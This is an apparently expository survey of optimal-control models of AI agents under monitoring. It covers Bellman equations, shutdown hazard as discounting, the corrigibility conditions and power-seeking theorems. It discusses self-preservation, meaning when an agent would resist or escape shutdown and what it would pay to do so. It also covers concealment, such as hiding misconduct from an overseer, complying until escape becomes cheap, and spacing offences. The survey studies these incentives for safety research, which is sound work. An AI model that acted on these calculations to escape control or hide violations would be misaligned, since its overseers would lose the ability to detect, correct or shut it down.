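# Optimal control models of AI agents under monitoring and intervention

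## Decision processes, overseers and the shutdown problem

Optimal control is the mathematics of how best to steer a system over time. For about a decade, AI safety researchers have applied it to an AI agent that pursues an objective while an overseer, either a person or another program, watches it and can stop, overrule or change it. They use these models to study when an optimal agent would accept such interference and when it would resist, which objectives and constraints change the answer, and how often the overseer should look. Agents in these models resist because they usually collect no further reward once they stop running, and the models don't need to assume that an agent cares whether it is on or off.

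### States, actions and value

Most of the models are Markov decision processes or are built from one. At each step, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

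A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards it brings in, with later rewards discounted. Take a very simple agent, which does the same job at every step and earns r each time. Its value is

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ).

With r = 1, the total discounted reward r/(1 − γ) is 100 when γ = 0.99. It is only 10 when γ = 0.9, because rewards more than a few dozen steps away then hardly count.

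This agent has nothing to decide, so give it a choice. In any step it may skip work, earn nothing, and upgrade its tools, after which it earns 1.2 per step for good. The best policy follows from the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value of a state under the best policy is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. A search over whole futures thus becomes a comparison of single steps. For γ = 0.9 the upgraded state is worth 12, so upgrading is worth 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, against 10 for never upgrading, and the agent upgrades at once. For γ = 0.8 the same sums give 4.8 against 5, and it keeps working. The break-even point is γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Put "disable the off switch" where the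 example has "upgrade", and this becomes an argument about shutdown: the agent pays something now for a better stream of reward later, and whether it pays depends heavily on γ.

### Continuous time and sudden jumps

A shutdown can come at any moment, so some models use continuous time. A discount rate ρ replaces the discount factor (γ = e^(−ρ) per unit of time), rewards arrive continuously, and the world stays in one state until it jumps to another at a random moment. Meng, Chen and Gao (2026) define such a process term by term in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes*. Its central term is the jump rate λ(s′ | s, a). Over a very short time dt, the chance of a jump from s to s′ is about λ dt, and the agent's action can raise or lower this chance.

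The Bellman equation carries over with a little algebra. During dt the agent earns R dt, the future loses a fraction ρ dt of its worth, and each possible jump happens with probability λ dt. Enter these in the Bellman equation, cancel V(s) from both sides and divide by dt. What remains is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for a jump process:

ρ V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + Σ λ(s′ | s, a) (V(s′) − V(s)) }.

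V(s) can be read as the value of an investment. The return due on it at the rate ρ must equal the income it yields plus its expected capital gains and losses. For the simple worker there are no jumps, so ρV = r and V = r/ρ, which is again 100 for r = 1 and ρ = 0.01. If the overseer shuts the agent down at a rate h, the right-hand side gains a term −hV, and the value falls.

In *Discounted Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rates*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2011) proved an equation of this form for a very general class of processes, stated in terms of costs to minimise. They also showed that, under their conditions, a fixed rule from states to actions does as well as any policy that uses the whole history or randomises. Meng and colleagues instead use a finite-horizon version, which has a deadline. The value then depends on the time as well as the state, a term for its rate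 of change replaces discounting, and the best action can depend on how much time is left. An agent about to finish its task may therefore treat the same overseer differently from an agent that has just begun.

### Beliefs in place of states

Both equations assume that the decision maker knows the state. An overseer often does not, because it may be unable to observe whether the agent is working as intended, which is what it most wants to know. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) treats the general case, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the decision maker cannot observe the state directly but receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. It uses them to maintain a belief state, which is the probability it assigns to each possible hidden state, and updates this by Bayes' rule.

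Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is faulty. The overseer's monitor raises an alarm in 80% of checks on a faulty agent and in 5% of checks on a sound one. After an alarm, the probability of a fault rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. After a check with no alarm, it falls from 10% to about 2.3%.

The 64% belief can now serve as the state. Two overseers who reach it through different histories face the same odds from then on. The expected reward of any action is an average over the two cases, weighted 64 to 36, and the next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the next observation. Beliefs therefore satisfy the Markov assumption even though the raw observations do not, and the Bellman equation holds with the belief in place of s. However, the belief grows with the number of hidden states. It is one number for two hidden states and 999 numbers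 for a thousand, and Rodriguez, Parr and Koller point out that computing or even representing the full belief becomes intractable in large problems. Many models of oversight assume that this difficulty does not arise.

### Where an intervention enters the model

Monitoring gives the overseer information, while an intervention changes what the agent does. There are three kinds of intervention. A shutdown ends the agent's run. An override replaces the agent's chosen action with another while the run continues. A correction changes the agent's objective or policy from then on.

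Models usually represent shutdown as a transition between states. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) takes an agent like the simple worker, which earns r per step, and adds a probability p per step that humans switch it off. Once switched off, the agent moves to a state that it never leaves and where it earns zero. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many decision problems represent shutdown in this way, as a "1-cycle", a state that leads only back to itself. The modeller chooses the reward of zero in the off state. If the agent earned −1 per step while running, instead of 1, the same zero would make the off state the best one for the agent.

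An override changes the policy executed in the environment. If the overseer substitutes action b for the agent's action a with probability q, the next state is s′ with probability (1 − q) P(s′ | s, a) + q P(s′ | s, b). A modeller can write this as a changed policy or as a changed transition rule. Both give the same behaviour as long as nobody learns from it, but the choice between them matters when the agent learns.

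Correction changes the agent's reward or directly changes its policy. Until the correction arrives, the agent evaluates everything by its old reward R, including what happens after the correction. Suppose the simple worker earns 1 per step under R, and the corrected agent would do different work that earns 0.2 per step under R. With γ = 0.9, an immediate correction cuts the value under R from 10 to 2, however good the new work is under the new reward.

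A fourth way to model intervention is as information, such as a request to stop, that the overseer gives the agent. In *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the agent observes that the shutdown button has been pressed and then chooses whether to stop. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates the agent's early decisions, the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey, the shutdown itself, and the human's utility. Its example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time that a user spends with it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new chat window after receiving the request. The separation also covers an agent that obeys but fails to stop because subagents it created earlier keep running, and a human who pulls the plug regardless of what the agent decides.

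### Three optimisation problems

In Saklakov's model, the agent optimises. It takes the shutdown probability p as given and compares accepting it with incurring a one-off cost to escape it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the AI system as a fixed, "frozen black-box" policy and optimises the overseer's decisions. While in charge, the human chooses how to act on the project and how much effort to put into checking. The human also sets the rates at which control passes to the AI and back, weighing the project's benefits against the costs of operation, supervision, risk and handovers. In Soares and colleagues' work, the designer chooses the objective and must accept whatever an agent maximising it does.

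Readers can easily misapply a result from one of these problems to another. Yan and colleagues can find a good checking schedule for an AI system that makes mistakes in clusters, but they do not re-optimise the AI's policy in response to the schedule, so their result offers no assurance about an agent that behaves well only when watched. They also assume that the supervisor sees incidents and their types promptly, and say that delayed detection would need a different observation model. Similarly, a proof that resistance benefits the agent at a fixed p does not show what happens when the overseer changes p in response. Once both sides adapt, the problem is a game, and the best plan against a fixed opponent may no longer be best. Saklakov partly addresses this by asking what a human who foresees the agent's incentive would do.

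The designer's problem is the hardest of the three to state well because it contains the agent's problem. Soares and colleagues reduce it to three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes o, which shows whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and takes a final action a₂. It chooses a₂ to maximise a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂), and a₁ to maximise the expected value of U, knowing how it will choose a₂. The designer must build U from U_N, a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down the ordinary goal, and U_S, which rewards shutting down.

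### The shutdown problem and the 2015 conditions

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. Soares and colleagues presented it as a small version of a wider problem, which they named corrigibility. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describe the wider problem as whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake they made in building it.

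The 2015 paper first describes a corrigible agent informally. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents. For the shutdown button the paper then sets five conditions on the utility function U:

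1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Without the fifth condition, the problem would be trivial, since a machine that never did anything would satisfy the others. The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. If the agent expects more utility with the button unpressed, it gains by preventing the press, and if it expects more with the button pressed, it gains by causing it. Utility indifference, an early proposal, tries to make the two expected utilities equal. The fourth condition addresses a practical problem that Everitt and colleagues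 also describe, which is that copies of an agent running on other machines may never get the message that the original has stopped.

None of the constructions in the 2015 paper met all five conditions, and the paper describes a tension between the last two that better engineering might not remove. An agent that writes control software for heavy machinery can spend time making the machinery obey a stop command or pursuing U_N, so its designers must decide how much of U_N it should give up. If the agent has to ensure obedience at any sacrifice to U_N, it might pour resources into repeatedly verifying that it can still shut down. The paper also acknowledges that its U_S assumes away a hard problem, since somebody has to define a safe shutdown for an agent halfway through putting up a building.

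The five conditions are still the reference point for corrigibility, and Nayebi (2026) paraphrases them as its definition. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no algorithm so far satisfied all of the informal criteria, and they proposed a definition based on behaviour instead of incentives. Their definition requires that the agent always shuts down on request, that it ensures the human is "vigilant", meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever the available information suggests stopping is better than continuing, and that it is "cautious", meaning that shutting it down does not leave the human worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline. Without the third requirement, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that the three requirements together guarantee the human an expected utility of at least zero, which they treat as neutral.

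One can test for this guarantee without access to the agent's internals. As its authors point out, it is weaker than the 2015 description in one respect. An agent that cured cancer but manipulated people into giving it more computing power along the way could still qualify, because the good outweighs the harm. The guarantee also depends on which human oversees the agent, so a change of overseer can undo it.

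### The 2025 case for control theory

All of this work borrows from control theory piecemeal. In the position paper *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that the field should borrow systematically, and identifies two gaps. First, much alignment research consists of observations about specific models, without the formal apparatus needed to generalise or compare them. Second, the field has no shared account of where in an AI system each safety measure acts, or of how measures at different points interfere with one another. To address the second gap, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour up to governance, each with its own measurements and means of control.

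The paper also argues that such methods can be applied to models with billions of parameters, despite their complexity, because stochastic and robust control are designed for uncertain systems and approximate models can still yield safety bounds. It responds to the objection that any formal objective invites gaming by arguing that every method based on optimisation has this problem, and that control theory at least has tools for worst cases.

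A harder example would better support the first reply. Perrier's worked case treats a model's output as a single score that depends linearly on the weights, plus noise, and uses a standard filter to estimate the weights from the score. Developers already have the weights but lack an account of what the weights will do. The modelled system also has no objective of its own, so the example cannot address resistance to intervention. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations in the paper's mathematical primer allow for smooth motion and continuous noise but have no term for a sudden jump such as a shutdown. Perrier lists the interaction between AI agents and human overseers as future work. In 2026, Saklakov studied this interaction from the agent's side, and Yan and colleagues studied it from the overseer's.

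## The value of staying switched on

### Shutdown risk as extra discounting

Take the simple worker of the previous section, which earns r per step, and let an overseer shut it down with probability p after each step. It is still running at step t with probability (1 − p)^t, so its value is

V = r + γ(1 − p) r + γ²(1 − p)² r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The Bellman equation gives the same result in one line, V = r + γ(1 − p)V, because the off state contributes zero. For γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown per step (p = 0.01) reduces the expected value of the run by about half, from 100r with no overseer to 50.25r.

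In continuous time, the equation for jump processes becomes ρV = r − hV, where h is the shutdown hazard, so that

V = r / (ρ + h).

With ρ and h both at 0.01 this is 50r.

In both formulas, the risk of shutdown plays the same role as discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) shows that this holds for every policy in any such process. An agent that discounts by γ in a safe environment assigns the same values as an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) derives the continuous-time counterpart, a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation in which the hazard replaces the discount rate.

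A hazard that the agent cannot influence therefore only makes it more short-sighted. The agent that could upgrade its tools did so whenever γ exceeded about 0.83. At γ = 0.9, a 10% chance of shutdown per step lowers its effective discount factor to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it no longer upgrades. The hazard has other effects once the agent can act to lower it.

### What an agent would pay to remove the risk

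Saklakov gives the agent one such action. It spends a step taking control away from the overseer, pays a one-off cost C and earns nothing during that step. From the next step on it earns r forever, with no risk of shutdown. Escaping is then worth −C + γr/(1 − γ), and the agent prefers it to staying under oversight whenever C is below

C* = γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 this is 99r − 50.25r = 48.75r. The agent would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to be rid of a 1% risk. The threshold is very sensitive to both parameters, as these values (in units of r) show:

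| γ | p | Value under oversight | Value of escaping at no cost | Threshold cost C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.17 | 99 | 89.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9.17 | 9 | −0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 9.91 | 9 | −0.91 |

Where the threshold is negative, the agent would not escape even if C were 0. When C = 0, it escapes only if p exceeds ((1 − γ)/γ)², which is about 1.2% for γ = 0.9 and about 0.01% for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.5 the bound is 100%, so an agent that short-sighted never gains by escaping.

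It would be a mistake to take much comfort from the negative entries. They arise because the agent has to stop work for a whole step in order to escape. An agent with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01 that could disable the switch without missing any work would pay up to 0.83r to do it. In continuous time, where an escape can be instantaneous, the most an agent would pay is

r/ρ − r/(ρ + h) = (r/ρ) × h/(ρ + h),

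which is positive for any positive hazard. The agent would give up the fraction h/(ρ + h) of what an unmonitored run is worth, so what matters is how large the hazard is compared with the agent's own discount rate.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Saklakov assumes that an escape always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and that a failed attempt ends the run. At p = 0.01 and zero cost, the agent tries to escape only if 99q exceeds 50.25, so q has to be above about 51%. At p = 0.001 the threshold rises to 92%, because an agent that the overseer rarely shuts down has more to lose from a failed attempt. If escape costs 10r, the threshold at p = 0.01 is 61%.

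These figures depend heavily on what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt goes unnoticed, the agent only wastes the step and faces the usual 1% chance of shutdown at the end of it. The attempt is then worthwhile whenever q exceeds about 2%. An overseer that reliably detects failed attempts and responds to them thus raises the threshold for q from about 2% to 51%, without changing the off switch.

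The second assumption is that p is constant and the agent knows it. An overseer who becomes suspicious may raise p by shutting the agent down more readily. If the agent can still escape, the table shows that raising p from 1% to 10% at γ = 0.99 lifts the threshold from 48.75r to 89.83r. Shutting the agent down more readily therefore makes escape more attractive, unless it also makes escape harder.

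An agent may also have to learn the hazard from experience, but it can never observe its own shutdown and then carry on. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied this problem for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment. They proved that, as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk along its actual course of action converges to zero, whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it.

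Suppose the agent believes that the hazard is constant but unknown, and exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.01. Under the updating rule that Schultheis and colleagues use, its expected hazard after surviving for a time t is 1/(100 + t), or 0.001 after 900 units of time. With ρ = 0.01, the most reward it would give up to remove the risk starts at about 40r, compared with 50r for a known hazard of 0.01, and falls to about 8r after 900 units. Long experience of a tolerant overseer therefore weakens the incentive to escape, at least if the agent learns in this way.

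It also means a single discount factor no longer describes the agent's situation. Fedus and colleagues tested this in a small simulated environment where the agent picks one of several paths, longer paths lead to larger rewards, and each episode has its own hidden hazard. An agent whose discounting reflected the spread of possible hazards estimated the path values with a mean squared error of 0.002. With any single discount factor they tried, the error was at least 0.566. The threshold costs in the table are therefore right for an agent that knows p, but can be very inaccurate for one that does not.

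Saklakov's third simplification is that the agent chooses between escaping now and never escaping. This holds if the cost of escaping is fixed and success is certain, because waiting then only adds risk. It fails if the agent grows more capable. For example, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 as before, if escaping costs 60r today but only 10r after 50 steps, escaping now is worth 39r and complying forever is worth 50.25r. Complying for 50 steps and then escaping is worth about 64r, even with a 39% chance that the overseer shuts the agent down first. This seems to me the most important of the three failures for anyone monitoring such an agent.

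For its first 50 steps, the agent behaves exactly like one that will never resist, so a record of compliance does not distinguish the two.

### Adding a constant to every reward

All of these results assume that r is positive, which matters because the agent can be shut down. In a process that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. With shutdown, the ranking can change, because the value of the off state stays at zero while the values of the other states shift. The worker's value becomes (r + k)/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and its threshold cost changes in proportion to r + k. With r = 1 and k = −2, a run is worth −50.25, and the agent would give up some reward to bring about shutdown.

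Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment and never receives negative rewards avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that some alternative has a positive value. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, such an agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. They suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, because the agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe means of self-destruction is a significant design problem.

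A designer can make the simple worker indifferent to shutdown by setting k = −r, but then every step is worth nothing and the agent has no reason to work. This approach fails for agents whose prospects vary. If one job yields a reward of 1 per step and another yields 0.2, subtracting 0.6 from both makes the agent resist shutdown in the first job and seek it in the second. Compensating payments, covered later, avoid this by adjusting to the agent's situation.

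A designer who adds a constant to every reward for convenience could also create a motive to resist shutdown without meaning to. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove that this adds exactly the constant times a survival probability to their (normalised) objective. Their example is an engineer who wants a simulated body to walk with little effort f and writes the reward as 1 − f to keep it positive. The 1 gives the agent an incentive to survive if it can be terminated, and would otherwise be irrelevant. Milosevic and colleagues deliberately make good use of this incentive. The next section discusses how common such motives are across all possible reward functions.

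### When the risk depends on conduct

Real overseers do not usually shut agents down at random. Let the shutdown probability p(s, a) depend on the state and on what the agent does. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ(1 − p(s, a)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }.

An act that brings a one-off gain g, leaves the next state unchanged and raises the chance of shutdown by δ is worthwhile only if g is greater than γδV, where V is the value of continuing to run. An agent with γ = 0.99 that otherwise faces no risk of shutdown has V = 100r, so a 5% chance of shutdown deters any act that gains less than 4.95r. With γ = 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.45r. Far-sighted agents would give up the most reward to escape oversight, but they are also the easiest to deter, because both effects are proportional to the value they would lose if shut down.

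Robotics researchers use this kind of deterrence in training. In the simplest version, *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), any constraint violation ends the episode. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues tried this in *CaT* (2024) on a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, and the robot earned no reward. If every small violation ends the episode, the agent can't learn how to recover. They instead made the probability of termination grow with the size of the violation, up to a cap. In simulation on flat ground, the resulting policy broke its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a rival method, and earned more reward. Milosevic and colleagues applied a related method to a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles. It matched the best gait realism of a specialised reference method and reached its highest score after 21 million training steps, compared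 with 90 million for the reference.

However, the threat of termination does not deter every violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) adopts Chane-Sane and colleagues' rule and notes that only the worst violation at any moment affects the risk of termination. A robot already committing one serious violation can therefore add lesser ones without raising that risk. Milosevic and colleagues describe a related problem with a two-state example in which their survival measure stays the same while the total harm from violations grows without limit. Limiting the risk of termination therefore does not limit total harm. The formula γδV suggests why one should expect this, since an agent that is likely to be shut down soon anyway has a low V and the threat of shutdown does little to deter it.

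### An overseer with a memory

In these robotics methods the designer writes down the constraints. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an agent that does not know what its overseer objects to. In their Termination Markov decision process, each action has a cost c(s, a) that the agent never observes, and the overseer adds up these costs as the run goes on. If the total so far is C, the overseer ends the run at that step with probability

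σ(C − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The constant b sets the risk of being switched off for an agent with a clean record. With b = 5, that risk is 0.7% per step. The risk rises to 12% when C = 3 and to 50% when C = 5. The added risk from an offence persists, so an agent at C = 3 has only about a 28% chance of staying switched on for the next ten steps, even if it does nothing else wrong. Costs can be negative, so good conduct can offset earlier offences.

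The termination probability depends on the whole history, which would normally rule out the Bellman equation. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the agent loses nothing by remembering only its current state and C. Under a given policy, the value of an action, with C already including that action's cost, satisfies

Q(s, a, C) = R(s, a) + (1 − σ(C − b)) E[Q(s′, a′, C + c(s′, a′))].

The factor 1 − σ(C − b) does the work of γ. It is a dynamic discount factor, which falls from 0.993 for a clean record to 0.88 at C = 3, so an agent in bad standing rationally becomes more short-sighted. If all costs are zero, the factor is constant and the model reduces to the random shutdown of the simple worker. (The paper prints this constant as σ(−b), which by its own definitions is the chance of termination.)

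The agent has to infer the costs of its actions from the terminations. Steps without a termination also help, because they are evidence that the accumulated cost is still low. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the error in an action's estimated cost falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Learning is slowest when the overseer almost never or almost always steps in, because one more costly action then barely changes the probability of termination.

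For larger problems, the method trains three neural networks to predict the costs and uses the lowest of their estimates in the dynamic discount factor. It was tested in a driving game that rewards the agent for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger secretly dislikes the coins on the road. The method earned an average of 8.7, against 5.3 for a standard learner that ignored termination and 5.9 for one that received a fixed penalty when terminated. Without the dynamic discount factor, it earned 6.9.

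In a second version, five people marked the points in recorded drives at which they would stop the car out of "continual discomfort", and the researchers trained a simulated passenger on the resulting 512 examples. The basic method scored 8.3 and the learner with the penalty scored 7.4, a difference well within the variation between runs. A variant that also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward scored 11.8. The human data thus support the general approach more clearly than they support the dynamic discount factor by itself, although removing that factor lowered the score to 5.9.

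### Deterrence and concealment

An overseer can only react to what it notices. The added risk δ from a bad act is therefore the chance that the overseer notices the act multiplied by the chance that it then shuts the agent down. The agent can lower δ by behaving better or by being harder to observe, and the Bellman equation does not favor the first over the second.

The agent with V = 100r and γ = 0.99 could gain 3r from an act of misconduct. If the overseer notices such acts 10% of the time and responds to half of those it notices, δ is 5%, the expected loss is 4.95r, and the agent refrains. If the agent could reduce the chance of notice to 2% by giving up r, the expected loss would fall to 0.99r, and misconduct with concealment would bring a net gain of about r. The prospect of losing V, which deterred the act when the agent couldn't conceal it, would then give the agent a reason to conceal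 it.

False alarms interrupt work, and they can also give well-behaved agents the same motive to hide. An overseer that wrongly shuts down a good agent with probability 1% per step puts it in the same position as the simple worker, which would give up as much as 48.75r to escape. If the overseer never stopped good conduct, a well-behaved agent would have nothing to gain from hiding.

Overseers can learn to make fewer mistakes. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) showed 160 people short summaries of a simulated car's driving and asked them in which of two scenes they would take over. Those who saw summaries chosen to make the car's behaviour predictable were better at picking the scene in which it was about to drive badly. But in a pilot study, people who had seen collisions in a summary tended to associate the agent with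 collisions, regardless of its speed or lane changes. If human overseers react mostly to striking events, an agent that learns from their reactions will mostly learn to avoid those events.

The overseer's memory also matters. The passenger in the driving game forgets offences after 30 of the agent's decisions. In a later model, from *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023), the influence of past events fades gradually. An agent facing such an overseer can space out its offences so that the total never gets high. If the agent learns as Martin and colleagues describe, each offence it survives also makes the overseer seem more lenient.

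None of this shows up in the robotics results, because the training program computes the violations directly and the robot cannot hide them. In the 2022 driving game, the agent likewise cannot stop the passenger from counting a coin. Tennenholtz and colleagues call avoiding termination and maximising reward "aligned" goals, because an agent that survives longer collects more. This is true in their model, but it applies equally to an agent that survives by hiding its violations. Their experiments score agents by reward alone, so an agent that found a way to commit violations unnoticed would have scored higher.

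## Which preferences lead an agent to avoid shutdown

Whether the simple worker resists shutdown depends on its rewards. Some researchers have looked for a more general result by counting how many possible reward functions lead to resistance. Others have looked for properties of an agent's preferences that guarantee resistance.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known counting result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains it with an agent whose first move takes it either into one of two rooms, where it still has choices, or into a state where it stays off permanently. Optimal agents tend to avoid the off state because entering it gives up every other option.

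The proof uses symmetry, which a smaller example illustrates. An agent can either switch off or enter a room with three states and settle in any of them. It is so patient that only the reward of the state it settles in matters. Take four different numbers, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and assign them as rewards to the off state and the three room states. The off state has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, an optimal agent enters the room. Any four different numbers give the same counts. With 99 states in the room, the off state has the highest reward in only 1% of the assignments.

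"Most reward functions" therefore means most rearrangements of any given set of rewards. The off state has a reward like any other state here, so the result doesn't depend on fixing that reward at zero, as Saklakov did. The result changes with how the modeller divides the world into states. Splitting each state in the room into ten near-copies would cut the share of assignments that favour shutdown from 25% to about 3%, although the agent would have no more real options.

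The theorem also does not apply directly to trained agents, because it is a count of reward functions and developers do not pick one at random. A trained agent may not even be optimal for any simple reward function. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) notes that Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many non-optimal decision rules, but that it is still a claim about the whole range of objectives and not about any particular agent. Avoiding shutdown is also not the same as causing a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that the argument would support a claim of catastrophe only if agents saw the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

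### New situations after training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to trained agents. It assumes that a trained agent has learned some reward function that produces the right behaviour in every state it met in training. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on, but cannot return to any familiar state. Training did not constrain the rewards of the unfamiliar states, so swapping those rewards among the states gives another reward function that is compatible with training.

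Suppose shutting down is optimal and brings a one-time reward r_off. The agent could instead go to a state that it can revisit, with reward r_back each time. Let V be the discounted number of visits, which is greater than 1. Since shutdown is optimal, r_off must be at least V × r_back. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on is worth at least V × r_off and shutting down only r_back, so the agent carries on. For example, with V = 10, r_off = 20 and r_back = 1, the agent first compares 20 for shutting down with 10 for carrying on, and shuts down. After the swap it compares 1 with 200, and carries on.

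The reverse does not hold, because an agent with rewards of 5 and 3 carries on both before and after the swap. The argument needs positive rewards, since revisiting a state with a negative reward lowers the total. With n states to revisit, at most one rearrangement in n + 1 favours shutdown.

Getting from this count to a probability requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible reward functions. Thorstad (2026) rejects this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, using the example of a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but these extra options hardly reduce the chance that the person will walk away. AI systems likewise learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely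 to steal an albino one.

This is a good objection to the equal probabilities. However, what an agent learns in training may make it more or less likely to resist shutdown. An agent that has learned to honour requests to stop may also honour a new kind of request, while one that has learned to finish its task no matter what may try to finish it when somebody wants it to stop. Thorstad grants that the lack of shutdown requests in training could be a real concern, but Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does not show how large that concern is.

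*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment would still accept it in a slightly different one. Its framework covers the suicidal agents that Martin and colleagues described, which the paper describes as fairly safe but not very useful, as well as agents that do some work and shut down later.

The simple worker example shows why stability requires a margin. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the worker complies whether the penalty for escaping is 60r or 49r, so a test at exactly 1% would not distinguish the two cases. With a 60r penalty, however, it keeps complying until the chance of shutdown reaches about 1.6%, while with a 49r penalty it switches to escaping at 1.01%.

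### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) makes no assumption about which goals are common. The agent in the paper can choose one of three actions toward its shutdown button: Leave, Prevent or Cause. If it chooses Leave, it assigns probability g to someone pressing the button. It assigns a lower probability, f, if it chooses Prevent and a higher one, h, if it chooses Cause. Pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately. The three actions have no other effects, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button.

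The agent has preferences over lotteries, which are sets of possible runs with a probability for each. The theorem assumes six things about these preferences:

1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
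3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between two prospects makes no difference to an agent that is indifferent between them.
5. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
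6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent will always choose Prevent if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers what happens after the button is pressed.

The proof compares the prospect after a press, P, with the prospect without one, U. P differs between Prevent, Leave and Cause only in the agent's record of interfering, and so does U. By the third and fourth conditions, the agent is indifferent to that record. By transitivity, an agent that prefers U to P after one of the three actions also prefers it after the others. Backward induction lets the agent treat each action as a mixture of P and U, and by Better Chances it then prefers Prevent, the action that makes U most likely.

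For example, suppose the probabilities of a press are 10% for Prevent, 50% for Leave and 90% for Cause, and that U is worth 10 to the agent and P is worth 4. The expected values are then 9.4 for Prevent, 7 for Leave and 4.6 for Cause. The theorem assumes only that the agent ranks U above P, so it shows which option the agent chooses but not how strongly the agent prefers it. The agent would still choose Prevent if doing so lowered the chance of a press only from 50% to 49.9%.

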